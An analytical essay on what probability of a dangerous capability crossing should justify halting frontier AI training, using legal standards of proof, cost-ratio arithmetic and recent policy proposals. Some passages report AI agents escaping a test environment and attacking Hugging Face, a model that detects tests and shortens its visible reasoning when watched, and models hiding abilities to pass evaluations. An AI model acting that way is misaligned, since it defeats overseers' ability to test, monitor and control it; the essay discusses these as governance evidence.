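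The figures in the 1 percent row are also the least reliable. They depend on how often a model that has crossed scores more than 2.6 points below its group's average, which is 0.46 percent of the time under the bell curve. Checking a frequency that low would take hundreds of models known to have crossed. If evaluators sometimes fail to bring out a model's full ability, for example by not giving it the right tools, models that have crossed will score low more often than the curve implies, and a low score should reassure the board less than it does here. The 50 percent row would change less because it depends on the middle of the curves.

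### Why a threshold does not fix the ratio of errors

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Many writers have turned this into a standard of proof of 10/11, or 91 percent. That is correct if he meant that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, but not if he meant that courts should make ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. DeKay shows that a 91 percent standard can produce any ratio of errors, depending on how well juries tell the guilty from the innocent and what share of defendants are guilty.

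The worked example supports his point. Under a 50 percent standard the two mistakes count as equally bad, but with the example's prior of 20 percent the board misses about 2.1 crossings for every false halt. With the same test and standard, the two errors are equally common if the prior is 50 percent, and there are 2.1 false halts for every missed crossing if it is 80 percent. If the prior stays at 20 percent but the test is weaker, with averages only one point apart, there are nearly seven missed crossings per false halt. Blackstone's 91 percent standard, applied to the original test and prior, gives about 90 missed crossings per false halt rather than ten.

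For runs right at the threshold, the threshold sets how many false halts are worth accepting to prevent one missed crossing. Suppose the probability of a crossing is exactly 1 percent in each of 100 runs. On average, one model has crossed and 99 have not, so halting all the runs prevents one missed crossing and causes 99 false halts. If R is 99, that trade is just worth making. The trade is better at higher probabilities and worse at lower ones. The overall ratio of errors depends on how many runs fall at each probability, which the board doesn't control.

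This matters for a charter because drafters may find it more natural to set a target for errors, such as "no more than one missed crossing for every ten false halts". A board can meet that target by ordering more false halts. Under the 50 percent standard, it could equalize the numbers of the two errors by stopping 40 more harmless runs per 1,000, which would make nobody safer. DeKay therefore objects to seeking a particular error ratio but not to using probability thresholds. Cullerne Bown (2018), in *The Criminal Justice System as a Problem in Binary Classification*, agrees that nobody has refuted DeKay's argument but responds by giving up probabilities. He proposes to judge criminal justice policies by a statistic calculated from the numbers of right and wrong verdicts, as engineers do when they evaluate search engines. A halting board would struggle to use his method, since it would have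 few decisions to count and might learn of a missed crossing only after a disaster.

The standard of proof depends on the cost of each error, not its frequency. Kaye (1987), in *Apples and Oranges*, criticizes a proposal that courts should meet the preponderance standard by making false alarms and misses equally likely. In his example, a court must decide which of two machines made a batch of computer chips, based on a sample of 100. Half of the poor machine's chips work, compared with 60 percent of the better machine's, and the poor machine makes twice as many batches. A rule that equalizes the two error rates, at about 15 percent each, gets 16 percent of cases wrong overall. Choosing whichever machine is more probable produces unequal error rates, 8 and 27 percent, but gets only 14 percent of cases wrong, so it is the better rule if both mistakes are equally bad.

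Kaye also warns against reading a statistical confidence level as the probability that a claim is true, a mistake AI evaluators could easily invite. In the worked example, a score of 1.645 is "significant at the 5 percent level" because a model that has not crossed would score that high only 5 percent of the time. A board member might take this to mean that a crossing is 95 percent likely. The probability of a crossing is actually 48 percent if the prior is 20 percent, and 7 percent if the prior is 2 percent. At R = 9, the same score would justify a halt with the higher prior but not with the lower one.

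## The case for halting when a crossing cannot be ruled out

A board that considers a missed crossing 99 times as bad as a false halt should stop training whenever the probability of a crossing exceeds 1 percent. Evaluators will seldom be able to show that the probability is lower than that, so in practice the board halts unless they can rule a crossing out. Some researchers and legislators want frontier training to stop on roughly these terms. They argue that a missed crossing may be irreversible, whereas officials can lift a false halt, so they would stop training over a small probability of a crossing and require the developer to prove that there is no danger.

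If the board halts a harmless run, the laboratory loses some months but can resume once better tests come back. If the board lets a dangerous run continue and someone uses the model to release a pathogen, no later order will undo the deaths. The majority in *Santosky v. Kramer* demanded stronger proof because wrongly granting the state's request was the mistake that no later proceeding could correct. In AI training, the irreparable mistake may be refusing a halt, so the same comparison favors requiring weaker proof for a halt.

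In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute address the danger of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that once a developer has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who might train another. They also think nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous capabilities. If they are right, a board that waits for clear proof of a crossing will get it only after governments already face the harder task of controlling both groups.

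The argument for placing the burden of proof on the developer is partly moral, since the developer creates the risk and so should justify it. The blogger thezvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, writes that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to keep going. The argument is also practical, because whoever carries the burden has to pay for the tests. A developer has better access to its own model than any outsider, but it has little reason to look hard for a crossing if others have to prove one.

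Other dangerous industries already work this way to some extent. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how companies estimate a risk before a major decision, compare it with a fixed limit and add safety measures if it is too high. American aviation guidance limits the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a plant's annual risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

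Those figures limit the probability of harm, though, and a crossing is not itself a harm. If a model that has crossed has a one in 50 chance of contributing to a catastrophe, a 1 percent probability of a crossing means a one in 5,000 chance of catastrophe. Koessler and her co-authors also consider risk estimates for AI too unreliable to be the sole basis of a decision. The comparison with aviation and nuclear power therefore supports putting the burden of proof on the developer, but a charter's drafters can't use it to choose a specific number.

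### What the proposals for a halt require

Proving a crossing is hard, and the main proposals largely avoid this by tying the halt to something easier to observe. Scher and colleagues have drafted an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations. That is slightly less than developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit computing power instead. They set the limit low because they think a limit that is too high would do far more damage than one that is too low.

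Article I of their draft also forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), citing uncertainty about where the danger begins. Under Article II, the coalition assumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so it doesn't have to prove the developer's intentions.

Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations are closer to the governing board's situation. An American and a Chinese inspector must both approve such a run in writing before it starts. During the run, the coalition's technical body can order a pause if monitoring "indicates worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", and the pause lasts until that body considers it safe to proceed. "Indicates" is a weak standard, much like "suggest" in the Carnegie Endowment primer, and the clause doesn't attach a probability to it.

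However, each member of the agreement's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can veto the technical body's decisions. Read literally, this lets a single government prevent a run from starting if it has doubts, but also cancel a pause if it is confident that the run can continue. The burden of proof is therefore on the developer before training, but shifts to those who want a halt once training is under way, which is when evidence about the model becomes available. To keep the burden on the developer throughout, the drafters would have to exempt pause orders from the veto.

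The agreement also has something like a preliminary injunction. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body can change the computing limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the ban to a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities matching or exceeding human ones across a broad range of tasks. The ban also covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The words about modification would matter to evaluators who suspect that a model needs only tools or tuning to become dangerous. They widen the definition of a crossing without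 specifying how sure a regulator must be that a model could easily be modified.

The bill's pause doesn't depend on evidence about any particular model, so even a developer with excellent evidence that its model was harmless would have to stop. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Until a new federal department is fully staffed and has issued safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. Afterwards, developers would need federal approval for each release and would have to give regulators full access to their systems, staff and facilities, as Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports.

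Under Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, people who recklessly breach certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would stop a company's training without any proof of danger, but a court could imprison the company's executives only on proof beyond a reasonable doubt. These different standards are consistent if the proof required should depend on how serious a mistake would be. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill long odds of passing a Republican-controlled Congress.

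Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, want an even earlier stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls for a pause in AI research and development "as soon as possible", followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. The aim is to prevent anyone from developing existentially dangerous AI until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely. This standard requires proof of safety, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to build such AI.

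Lifland would lift the pause if negotiations failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race. American developers would then resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. This exception is consistent with the break-even formula, under which the probability of a crossing must be higher to justify a halt when rivals would undo part of its benefit. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

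Supporters of a global pause disagree about whether companies and countries should be urged to stop on their own. The writer Scott Alexander favors a global pause but opposes urging unilateral halts. As thezvi summarizes his argument, such a campaign lowers the chances of getting through safely if the global pause never happens. Thezvi replies that people should stop helping to build something that might kill everyone, and adds that their practical differences are smaller than they look. Two people could agree on the probability of a crossing and still disagree about unilateral halts if they differ on how much harm a lone halt would prevent.

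### What developers did when they could not rule out a crossing

Developers have acted on similar reasoning. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a stricter set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for its model Claude Opus 4. Its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, said the company had not determined whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold, which concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the company could no longer clearly rule that out, as it had been able to do for earlier models. Anthropic released the model the same day, with added protections against theft and against its use for such weapons.

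OpenAI went further with its model GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, 2026, it said it could not rule out that the model would reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, as Reuters reported that month in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until August 28. It designated Astra as Critical on September 1 and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later.

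OpenAI restarted its largest run before it announced the finding. The finding didn't lead to another halt, though OpenAI's mid-2024 framework would have required one. The 2026 pause worked more like a preliminary injunction, because the company paused its most dangerous work while it tightened its controls.

The phrase "cannot rule out" may not have been the only cause of the pause. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) links it to the discovery that Astra was extremely good at hacking. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* links it to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A company that had just lost control of its agents had reasons to stop and repair its security, whatever it thought about a threshold.

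These decisions don't commit either company to halting all frontier training on the same evidence, because the measures they took cost less than a halt would. Suppose a measure costs the same whether or not the model has crossed, and prevents the whole harm of a crossing. Then F is the cost of the measure, M is the harm minus that cost, and the break-even probability is the cost divided by the harm. If safeguards cost 1, a six-month halt costs 50 and either would prevent a harm of 1,000, the developer should add safeguards when the probability of a crossing is above 0.1 percent and halt when it is above 5 percent. At 2 percent, the developer could add the safeguards and keep training while truthfully saying that it can't rule out a crossing.

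The phrase "cannot rule out" also doesn't specify a probability. One evaluator might use it at 2 percent and another at 40 percent, and company policies rarely give a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies, and none scored as high as 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would accept. Most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Rodriguez adds that OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Both companies' decisions show that precaution is possible under commercial pressure, but nobody outside the companies could have forced them to take it.

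### Safety cases and the developer's burden

A safety case is usually proposed as the way for a developer to meet the burden of proof. Stelling and colleagues define it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. OpenAI argued in September 2026 that safety cases should come before frontier training runs, which would shift the burden of proof to developers even before there is a model to test.

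Stelling and colleagues list three kinds of argument that a safety case can use: that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has them, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. If a charter defines a crossing by capability, only the first kind shows that no crossing has occurred. A developer who relies on safeguards or on the model's good behavior may be conceding a crossing while arguing that it would do little damage. That argument lowers M and can justify continuing, but not under a charter that stops training after any crossing. Drafters have to decide whether the developer must show that no crossing has occurred or only that the model is not dangerous.

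Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in November 2026 that would also put more of the burden of proof on developers. According to Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, the proposal includes mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models, safety thresholds they must meet before advancing further, and a government power to block models it considers unsafe. Amodei still rejects a general pause. He wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it "ever came to believe differently".

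Amodei and Lifland put the burden of proof for a general pause on opposite sides. Amodei would continue until he became convinced that safe development was impossible, while Lifland would stop until people knew with high confidence how to develop AI safely. They also differ on the consequences of stopping. Amodei fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first and that people would lose the technology's benefits.

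Some advocates of a pause distrust safety cases altogether. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, also of the AI Futures Project, argue that case-by-case regulation will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers. Common Dreams reports that they fear companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Lifland therefore prefers to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. He still thinks the government should be able to block training and releases, and accepts that this power would require contested judgment calls.

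Rodriguez reports that in tests of OpenAI's Astra, the model could tell it was being tested around half the time. When it learned that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less of it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. If OpenAI had been required to prove to the testers that Astra was safe, their answer would have been enough to stop the release, whereas a rule requiring the testers to prove danger would have allowed it.

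### When a low threshold becomes a standing ban

The main objection to the precautionary position is that it can require a halt without any evidence. If the prior probability of a crossing is 20 percent and the threshold is 1 percent, the board must halt training before the evaluators have run a single test. It can let training resume only after seeing evidence that a model that has not crossed would be about 25 times as likely to produce as one that has. The standard of proof then matters only for deciding when to resume, and a developer could fairly call the policy a ban on frontier training.

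The objection applies only to runs whose prior is above the threshold. Few people think a small model trained on a few chips has a 1 percent chance of crossing, and Scher and colleagues would let anyone train below 10²² operations without permission. But the rule is meant for frontier runs, whose prior is likely to be high.

Scher and colleagues want the ban to last until conditions have changed, possibly for decades. Their suggested conditions include a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They acknowledge that their plan would give up beneficial AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

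A ban of that length weakens the claim that a false halt is easy to reverse. Suppose a six-month halt costs 1 and the harm of a crossing is 100. If six months would prevent the whole harm, the break-even probability is 1 percent. If preventing it takes ten years, and each half-year costs as much as the first, the halt costs 20 and the break-even probability is 20 percent. Scher and colleagues doubt that even five years would be enough, so they could reply that six months would prevent very little. If it prevents only 5 of the 100, the break-even probability for the short halt is also 20 percent. The 1 percent figure combines the cost of a short halt with the benefit of a long one. Someone who thinks the harm is thousands of times worse than a six-month halt can still defend a ten-year halt at a low probability, but only by counting the full cost of ten years.

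Another reply is to specify in advance what proof would end the halt. In the earlier worked example, with a prior of 20 percent and a threshold of 1 percent, a single test clears only 27 percent of the models that have not crossed. If the evaluators combine the scores from two independent tests of the same quality, they clear 61 percent, and with four tests they clear 88 percent. Only about a quarter of 1 percent of the models that have crossed would pass the four combined tests. A low threshold is demanding, but with enough tests a developer with a harmless model can expect to meet it.

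This depends on the tests being independent, and they may share a weakness. Suppose that one in ten models that have crossed would look harmless on every available test, perhaps because the model hides its abilities or because the evaluators don't know how to bring them out. With a prior of 20 percent, 200 of 1,000 models have crossed, and 20 of those pass every test. Even if all 800 harmless models pass too, 20 of the 820 that pass have crossed, or 2.4 percent. More tests of the same kind can't bring the board's estimate below 1 percent, because that would require no more than 8 of the 200 to escape detection. If the prior were 5 percent, the same tests would bring the probability down to about 0.5 percent, and training could resume.

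A low threshold therefore amounts to a permanent ban when the prior is high and too many dangerous models can pass every test. Astra can recognize tests, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously, although a model can recognize a test without deliberately failing it. A charter could require other evidence, such as an examination of the model's inner workings, if researchers can make that reliable.

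The existing proposals are less exact about what would end a halt. The phrase "established consensus" leaves open how many experts may dissent. The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill would end once the new department was running and had issued its rules and review processes. That condition is easier to verify, but it doesn't require anyone to show that AI is safe. A government that never finished staffing the department could prolong the pause indefinitely, even if the evidence became reassuring.

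A more modest reply is to keep the low standard only for halts that would do little harm if they proved unnecessary. Fist and Khan make a related case in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They take seriously the possibility that AI systems will soon automate AI research, but they think AI should not be slowed lightly, because it might bring cures and other benefits. They recommend "low-regret" steps now, with minimal downside if the risks prove overblown, so that the government has the option to slow development later. A charter that followed this approach would let a board stop one run for a few weeks on a small probability of a crossing but require more evidence for a long or industry-wide halt.

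A halt that sacrifices little may also achieve little. Amodei announced in November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Lifland estimates that a six-week delay of this kind, with other research continuing, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model behind the estimate somewhat understates the effect. If a halt sacrifices a tenth as much and prevents a tenth as much harm, its break-even probability is unchanged. But Lifland's estimate covers only delay. Anthropic meant to use the six weeks to make the model safer, and any improvement would lower the break-even probability even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost as soon.

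## The case for requiring likely or near-certain proof before a halt

A board that halts whenever a crossing is more than 10 percent likely will stop many harmless runs. In the worked example with a prior of 20 percent, it orders about 405 halts in 1,000 runs, and 221 of them are false. A critic might ask the board to halt only if a crossing is more likely than not, which seems to avoid weighing false halts against missed crossings. Anyone who asks for clear and convincing evidence, or for near-certainty, has to argue that a false halt is the worse error.

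### More likely than not

A board that always acts on the more probable answer makes as few mistakes as its evidence allows. When the probability of a crossing is 40 percent, continuing is wrong in 40 of every 100 cases and halting in 60. In the worked example, a 50 percent standard leads to 112 errors per 1,000 runs, compared with 237 under a 10 percent standard and 159 under a 90 percent standard.

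The preponderance standard also seems fair to both sides. Since the burden of proof matters only for exact ties, the drafters needn't decide whether developers or their critics deserve the benefit of the doubt. A government that fears a catastrophe and one that fears falling behind could both sign the charter without conceding to the other. Even if they never agree on a cost ratio, the board can still apply the threshold of more than 50 percent.

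Schauer and Zeckhauser (1996) explain in *On the Degree of Confidence for Adverse Decisions* that the preponderance standard in civil courts reflects the view that turning away a deserving plaintiff is no less harmful than holding a blameless defendant liable. That view is plausible when two people dispute a sum of money. A board that counts a false halt and a missed crossing as one error each is assuming, perhaps unintentionally, that they are equally harmful. If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false halt, the 50 percent standard in the worked example causes twice the loss of the 10 percent standard, despite producing fewer than half as many errors.

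Disagreement about the costs doesn't make them equal either. Suppose three board members think a missed crossing is 1, 9 and 99 times as costly as a false halt, so they would halt at probabilities of 50, 10 and 1 percent. A 50 percent standard is exactly what the member least worried about a missed crossing wants. It would be a compromise only if another member wanted a threshold well above 50 percent. The board could instead default to a majority vote. If all three accept the same probability of a crossing and each votes by their own threshold, a majority will vote to halt whenever that probability exceeds 10 percent.

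A single member who is unsure of the costs has even less reason to choose 50 percent. If a false halt costs 1 and a missed crossing is equally likely to cost 1 or 99, a missed crossing costs 50 on average, so the break-even probability is about 2 percent.

The remaining argument for preponderance is that a fixed standard stops members from inflating their cost estimates during a crisis to get the result they want. This is a real advantage, but a standard fixed at 10 percent in the charter would have it too.

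A drafter who chooses preponderance must also specify whether the board should apply it to each condition or to the crossing as a whole. Schauer and Zeckhauser point out that when several facts bear on one decision, applying the same standard to each can leave the decision below that standard. Suppose a charter defines a crossing by three conditions: the model gives correct instructions for making a weapon, a novice can follow them, and the novice could not have found them elsewhere. If each is 60 percent likely and they are independent, the probability that all three hold is only 22 percent. A board that votes on each condition separately would still find a crossing.

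### What makes a halt costly

When a halt costs the same whether or not the model has crossed, the break-even probability is the cost of the halt divided by the harm it would avert. A 75 percent standard is therefore right only if the halt costs three-quarters as much as the harm it averts, and a 90 percent standard only if it costs nine-tenths as much. Someone who thinks a crossing could lead to mass deaths can accept those standards only if a halt would be extraordinarily costly or would do little good.

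A false halt delays whatever good the model would have done. Amodei (2026) expects that good to be very large. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

A missed crossing may do no harm if someone catches it in time. Suppose the harm would be 100 and a fully effective halt costs 10, so the break-even probability of a crossing is 10 percent. Now suppose evaluators would catch four out of five missed crossings in the next round of tests and order a halt before any harm occurred. If the model has crossed, continuing costs 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28 on average, only 18 more than halting at once. The break-even probability therefore rises to 10/28, or about 36 percent.

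The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face gives some support to this view. Amodei notes that no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, and the companies had a chance to learn from it. But he worries that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could use a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Developers can't count on getting another chance to learn if a more capable model attacks.

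### Rivals outside the agreement

If other developers keep training, a halt both costs more and achieves less. In the example, suppose that rivals outside the agreement would build a similar model during the halt, so that the halt averts only half of the harm, and that the lost lead adds 30 to the halt's cost. The halt then costs 40 and averts 50, so the break-even probability rises from 10 percent to 80 percent, even though estimates of the model's danger have not changed. If the lost lead cost 45, the halt would cost more than it saved even if a crossing were certain.

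Rivalry with China is a much stronger objection to long halts than to short ones. If the nearest Chinese company could catch up in around six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a six-month halt by American developers alone would use up the whole lead, whereas a six-week halt would use up about a quarter. Amodei himself thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

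In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) nonetheless calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like a roll of the dice, and argues that careful developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

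Amodei wants a pace slow enough for companies to make their models safe and for outside evaluators to confirm it. In his September essay he wrote that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the formula, the harm that a delay averts depends on what researchers can do with the time, and Amodei thinks they can do far more than they could three years ago.

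In September 2026, President Donald Trump rejected even a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. The newsletter writer Alberto quotes Trump in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying "whoever wins AI wins".

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

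None of these three positions includes a standard of proof. Anthropic's new condition depends on how far ahead the company is, not on how sure anyone is of a crossing. If Trump believes that the loser of the race loses everything, he has a reason to want training to continue even on a model that everyone agrees has crossed. That is an argument against any unilateral halt. People can cite all three positions as evidence that halting has large downsides, but not as support for a 75 or 90 percent standard of proof.

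An industry-drafted bill from October 2026 comes closer to a strict standard. According to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an organization that works on AI law, complained that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted the bill. By his account, it would restrict the government's ability to block dangerous models except when they pose imminent catastrophic harm. A regulator would have to show that the harm was both near and very large, which could be as hard as meeting a high standard of proof. The requirement doesn't specify how sure the regulator must be.

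### Halts for the wrong reasons

A halt can change who is ahead, so a member may want one for reasons unrelated to safety. When Amodei called for a slower pace, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to go public. Some White House officials had earlier called Anthropic's warnings a strategy for slowing rivals (Geo.tv, 2026). The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that Alberto quotes, described the slowdown proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development". In a joint laboratory, a member with its own national program would gain whenever the laboratory stopped and that program continued. A high standard of proof would prevent such a member from stopping a training run on thin evidence.

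But a board can also protect itself by giving less weight to an interested member's claims. Suppose a crossing is 5 percent likely, and an honest member raises the alarm about 90 percent of models that have crossed and 10 percent of those that haven't. That member's alarm raises the probability to 32 percent. If a member who wants delay raises the alarm about the same 90 percent of models that have crossed but also 60 percent of those that haven't, that member's alarm raises it only to 7 percent. A board with a 10 percent standard would halt after the first alarm but not the second. This works only if the board knows roughly how often each member raises false alarms, which it may not in the first years of an agreement. Independent evaluators who test the model themselves would make the members' motives matter less.

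A high standard also invites abuse by anyone who profits from continuing training. The developer controls the model and most of the records about it, and the more proof the board demands, the more the developer gains by withholding those records. Karpf concludes that the AI industry shouldn't police itself, which applies equally to a company that wants to continue training and to one that wants its rivals to stop.

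False halts may also weaken the board's authority. In the worked example, 55 percent of the halts ordered under a 10 percent standard are false, compared with 23 percent under a 50 percent standard and 5 percent under a 90 percent standard. Members who see repeated halts prove unnecessary may start to ignore the board or leave the agreement. A missed crossing that ended in disaster would presumably damage the board's authority even more, but would be far less frequent than false halts.

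Part of that damage comes from how the board explains itself. If it announces that a model has crossed, later tests can prove it wrong, but a harmless model doesn't contradict an announced 15 percent chance of a crossing. Similarly, passengers don't usually conclude that an airline was foolish to delay a flight over a bomb threat because nobody found a bomb. They might after the fifth delay, though, and a six-month halt is much longer than a flight delay.

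### Graver charges in international courts

International law offers another argument for strong proof. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court that decides disputes between states, requires stronger evidence for graver charges. In the Corfu Channel case (1949), the United Kingdom alleged that two Yugoslav warships had laid mines in Albanian waters at Albania's request or with its acquiescence. The ICJ found this collusion unproved because a charge of "such exceptional gravity" against a state required more certainty than the evidence provided. It still held Albania responsible for the explosions because Albania must have known about the mines and failed to warn approaching ships.

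The court has applied the same idea to genocide. In the Bosnian Genocide case (2007), it found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica but that their acts were not attributable to Serbia. In November 2026, the court for the first time held a state responsible for committing genocide, ruling by nine votes to six against Myanmar in a case The Gambia had brought over the Rohingya minority. Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) explains that the court kept two strict requirements from its earlier decisions. The evidence must be "fully conclusive", and where judges infer intent to destroy a group from a state's conduct, that intent must be the "only reasonable inference".

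A government that accuses another of training a model that could help people build weapons of mass destruction is also making a grave charge. A lawyer for the accused government could cite these cases to argue that the board needs near-certainty.

The judges still disagreed under the strict wording, however, splitting nine to six over whether the evidence was conclusive. The six dissenters thought the majority had failed to rule out other reasonable explanations and had diluted the standard by adding up evidence about context. A board of engineers and officials deciding whether to halt training may well disagree about its evidence too.

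The seriousness of an alleged wrong can also justify a higher standard of proof, because a mistaken finding would do great harm to the accused. How far this applies to a halt depends on whether the halt accuses anyone. Very serious wrongs are usually rare, but a court should account for that by starting with a low prior probability, which takes strong evidence to overcome. Raising the standard as well would count the rarity twice.

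### Preventing harm without punishing anyone

A model can reach a dangerous capability without any wrongdoing by its developer, so a board can stop the training run to prevent harm without finding anyone at fault or judging the developer's intentions. If the board also concluded that the developer had hidden test results and deserved a fine, it would be making an accusation, and the argument for strong proof would apply. A charter could set a low standard of proof for stopping the run and a high one for punishing the developer.

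The ICJ draws the same distinction. Under the Genocide Convention, as Akin explains, a state must act to prevent genocide once it knows, or should normally know, of a serious risk of genocide, and it may not wait until the genocide is complete. The duty to investigate arises on reasonable grounds for suspicion. A state that later accuses another of breaching the duty to prevent or punish genocide must prove the breach to a high level of certainty, according to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026). The court therefore demands strong proof that a state ignored a risk, but requires the state to act on much less. In the Bosnian case, it held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent genocide but not for committing it.

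The court also issued its own preventive order against Myanmar, about ten weeks after The Gambia filed its case on November 11, 2019. The order required measures to protect the Rohingya and preserve evidence. The court didn't decide whether Myanmar had committed genocide until just over seven years after the filing. If the judges had needed conclusive evidence before ordering any protection, the order would have come far too late to be useful.

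The Myanmar judgment also suggests how a board could deal with a developer that withholds evidence. Myanmar controlled much of the relevant information and refused to cooperate, so the court allowed itself to draw inferences more freely about matters that only Myanmar could know, but it did not require Myanmar to disprove genocide. A charter with a high standard of proof could likewise let the board draw inferences from a developer's refusal to hand over test results, without shifting the whole burden of proof to the developer.

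Schauer and Zeckhauser make the general case against applying the criminal standard of proof to other decisions. They begin with a police officer in Vermont who faced misdemeanor charges for harassing a colleague. The jury heard only one of five women ready to testify against him and acquitted him, and the police department immediately reinstated him. The department had treated the failure to prove a crime as a reason to keep him on, although conviction and dismissal have different consequences. They argue that the standard should depend on the decision, even when the alleged act is the same.

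They put proof beyond a reasonable doubt at about 95 percent, so a 6 percent chance of innocence is enough to acquit. If the harms of the two errors are reversed, a 6 percent chance of guilt is enough to act on. Their example is a school choosing among several applicants for a teaching job, one of whom may have sexually harassed students. The school can turn that person down privately and hire someone else. The same reasoning would support a halt at a 6 percent chance of a crossing if a missed crossing were 19 times as bad as a false halt, since the break-even probability would then be 5 percent.

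A halt is more public than that rejection, and the developer has no equally good training run to replace the one it loses. Schauer and Zeckhauser accept that such differences raise the standard of proof. A public finding can damage a person's reputation well beyond the decision at hand. People also rely on existing arrangements, so firing an employee should take more proof than refusing to hire one. By the same reasoning, a board would need more proof to stop a run midway than to refuse permission to start it. Schauer and Zeckhauser add that dismissal usually rules out rehiring, while an employer who keeps someone on can still dismiss them later. For a halt, this point supports a lower standard if the laboratory can resume training but nobody can undo the harm from a missed crossing.

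Their discussion of "degrees of innocence" also applies to false halts. Acting on a 6 percent probability of guilt seems more acceptable to them if the person very likely did something questionable than if the only evidence is that the applicant shares a name with a convicted offender, and 17 teachers in the country have that name. A model that falls just short of the threshold resembles the person who did something questionable, because a halt still gives the developer time to prepare for the next model. If the alarming score came from a mislabelled test file, the halt achieves nothing. A false halt can therefore do more harm in one run than in another, even when both runs have the same probability of a crossing.

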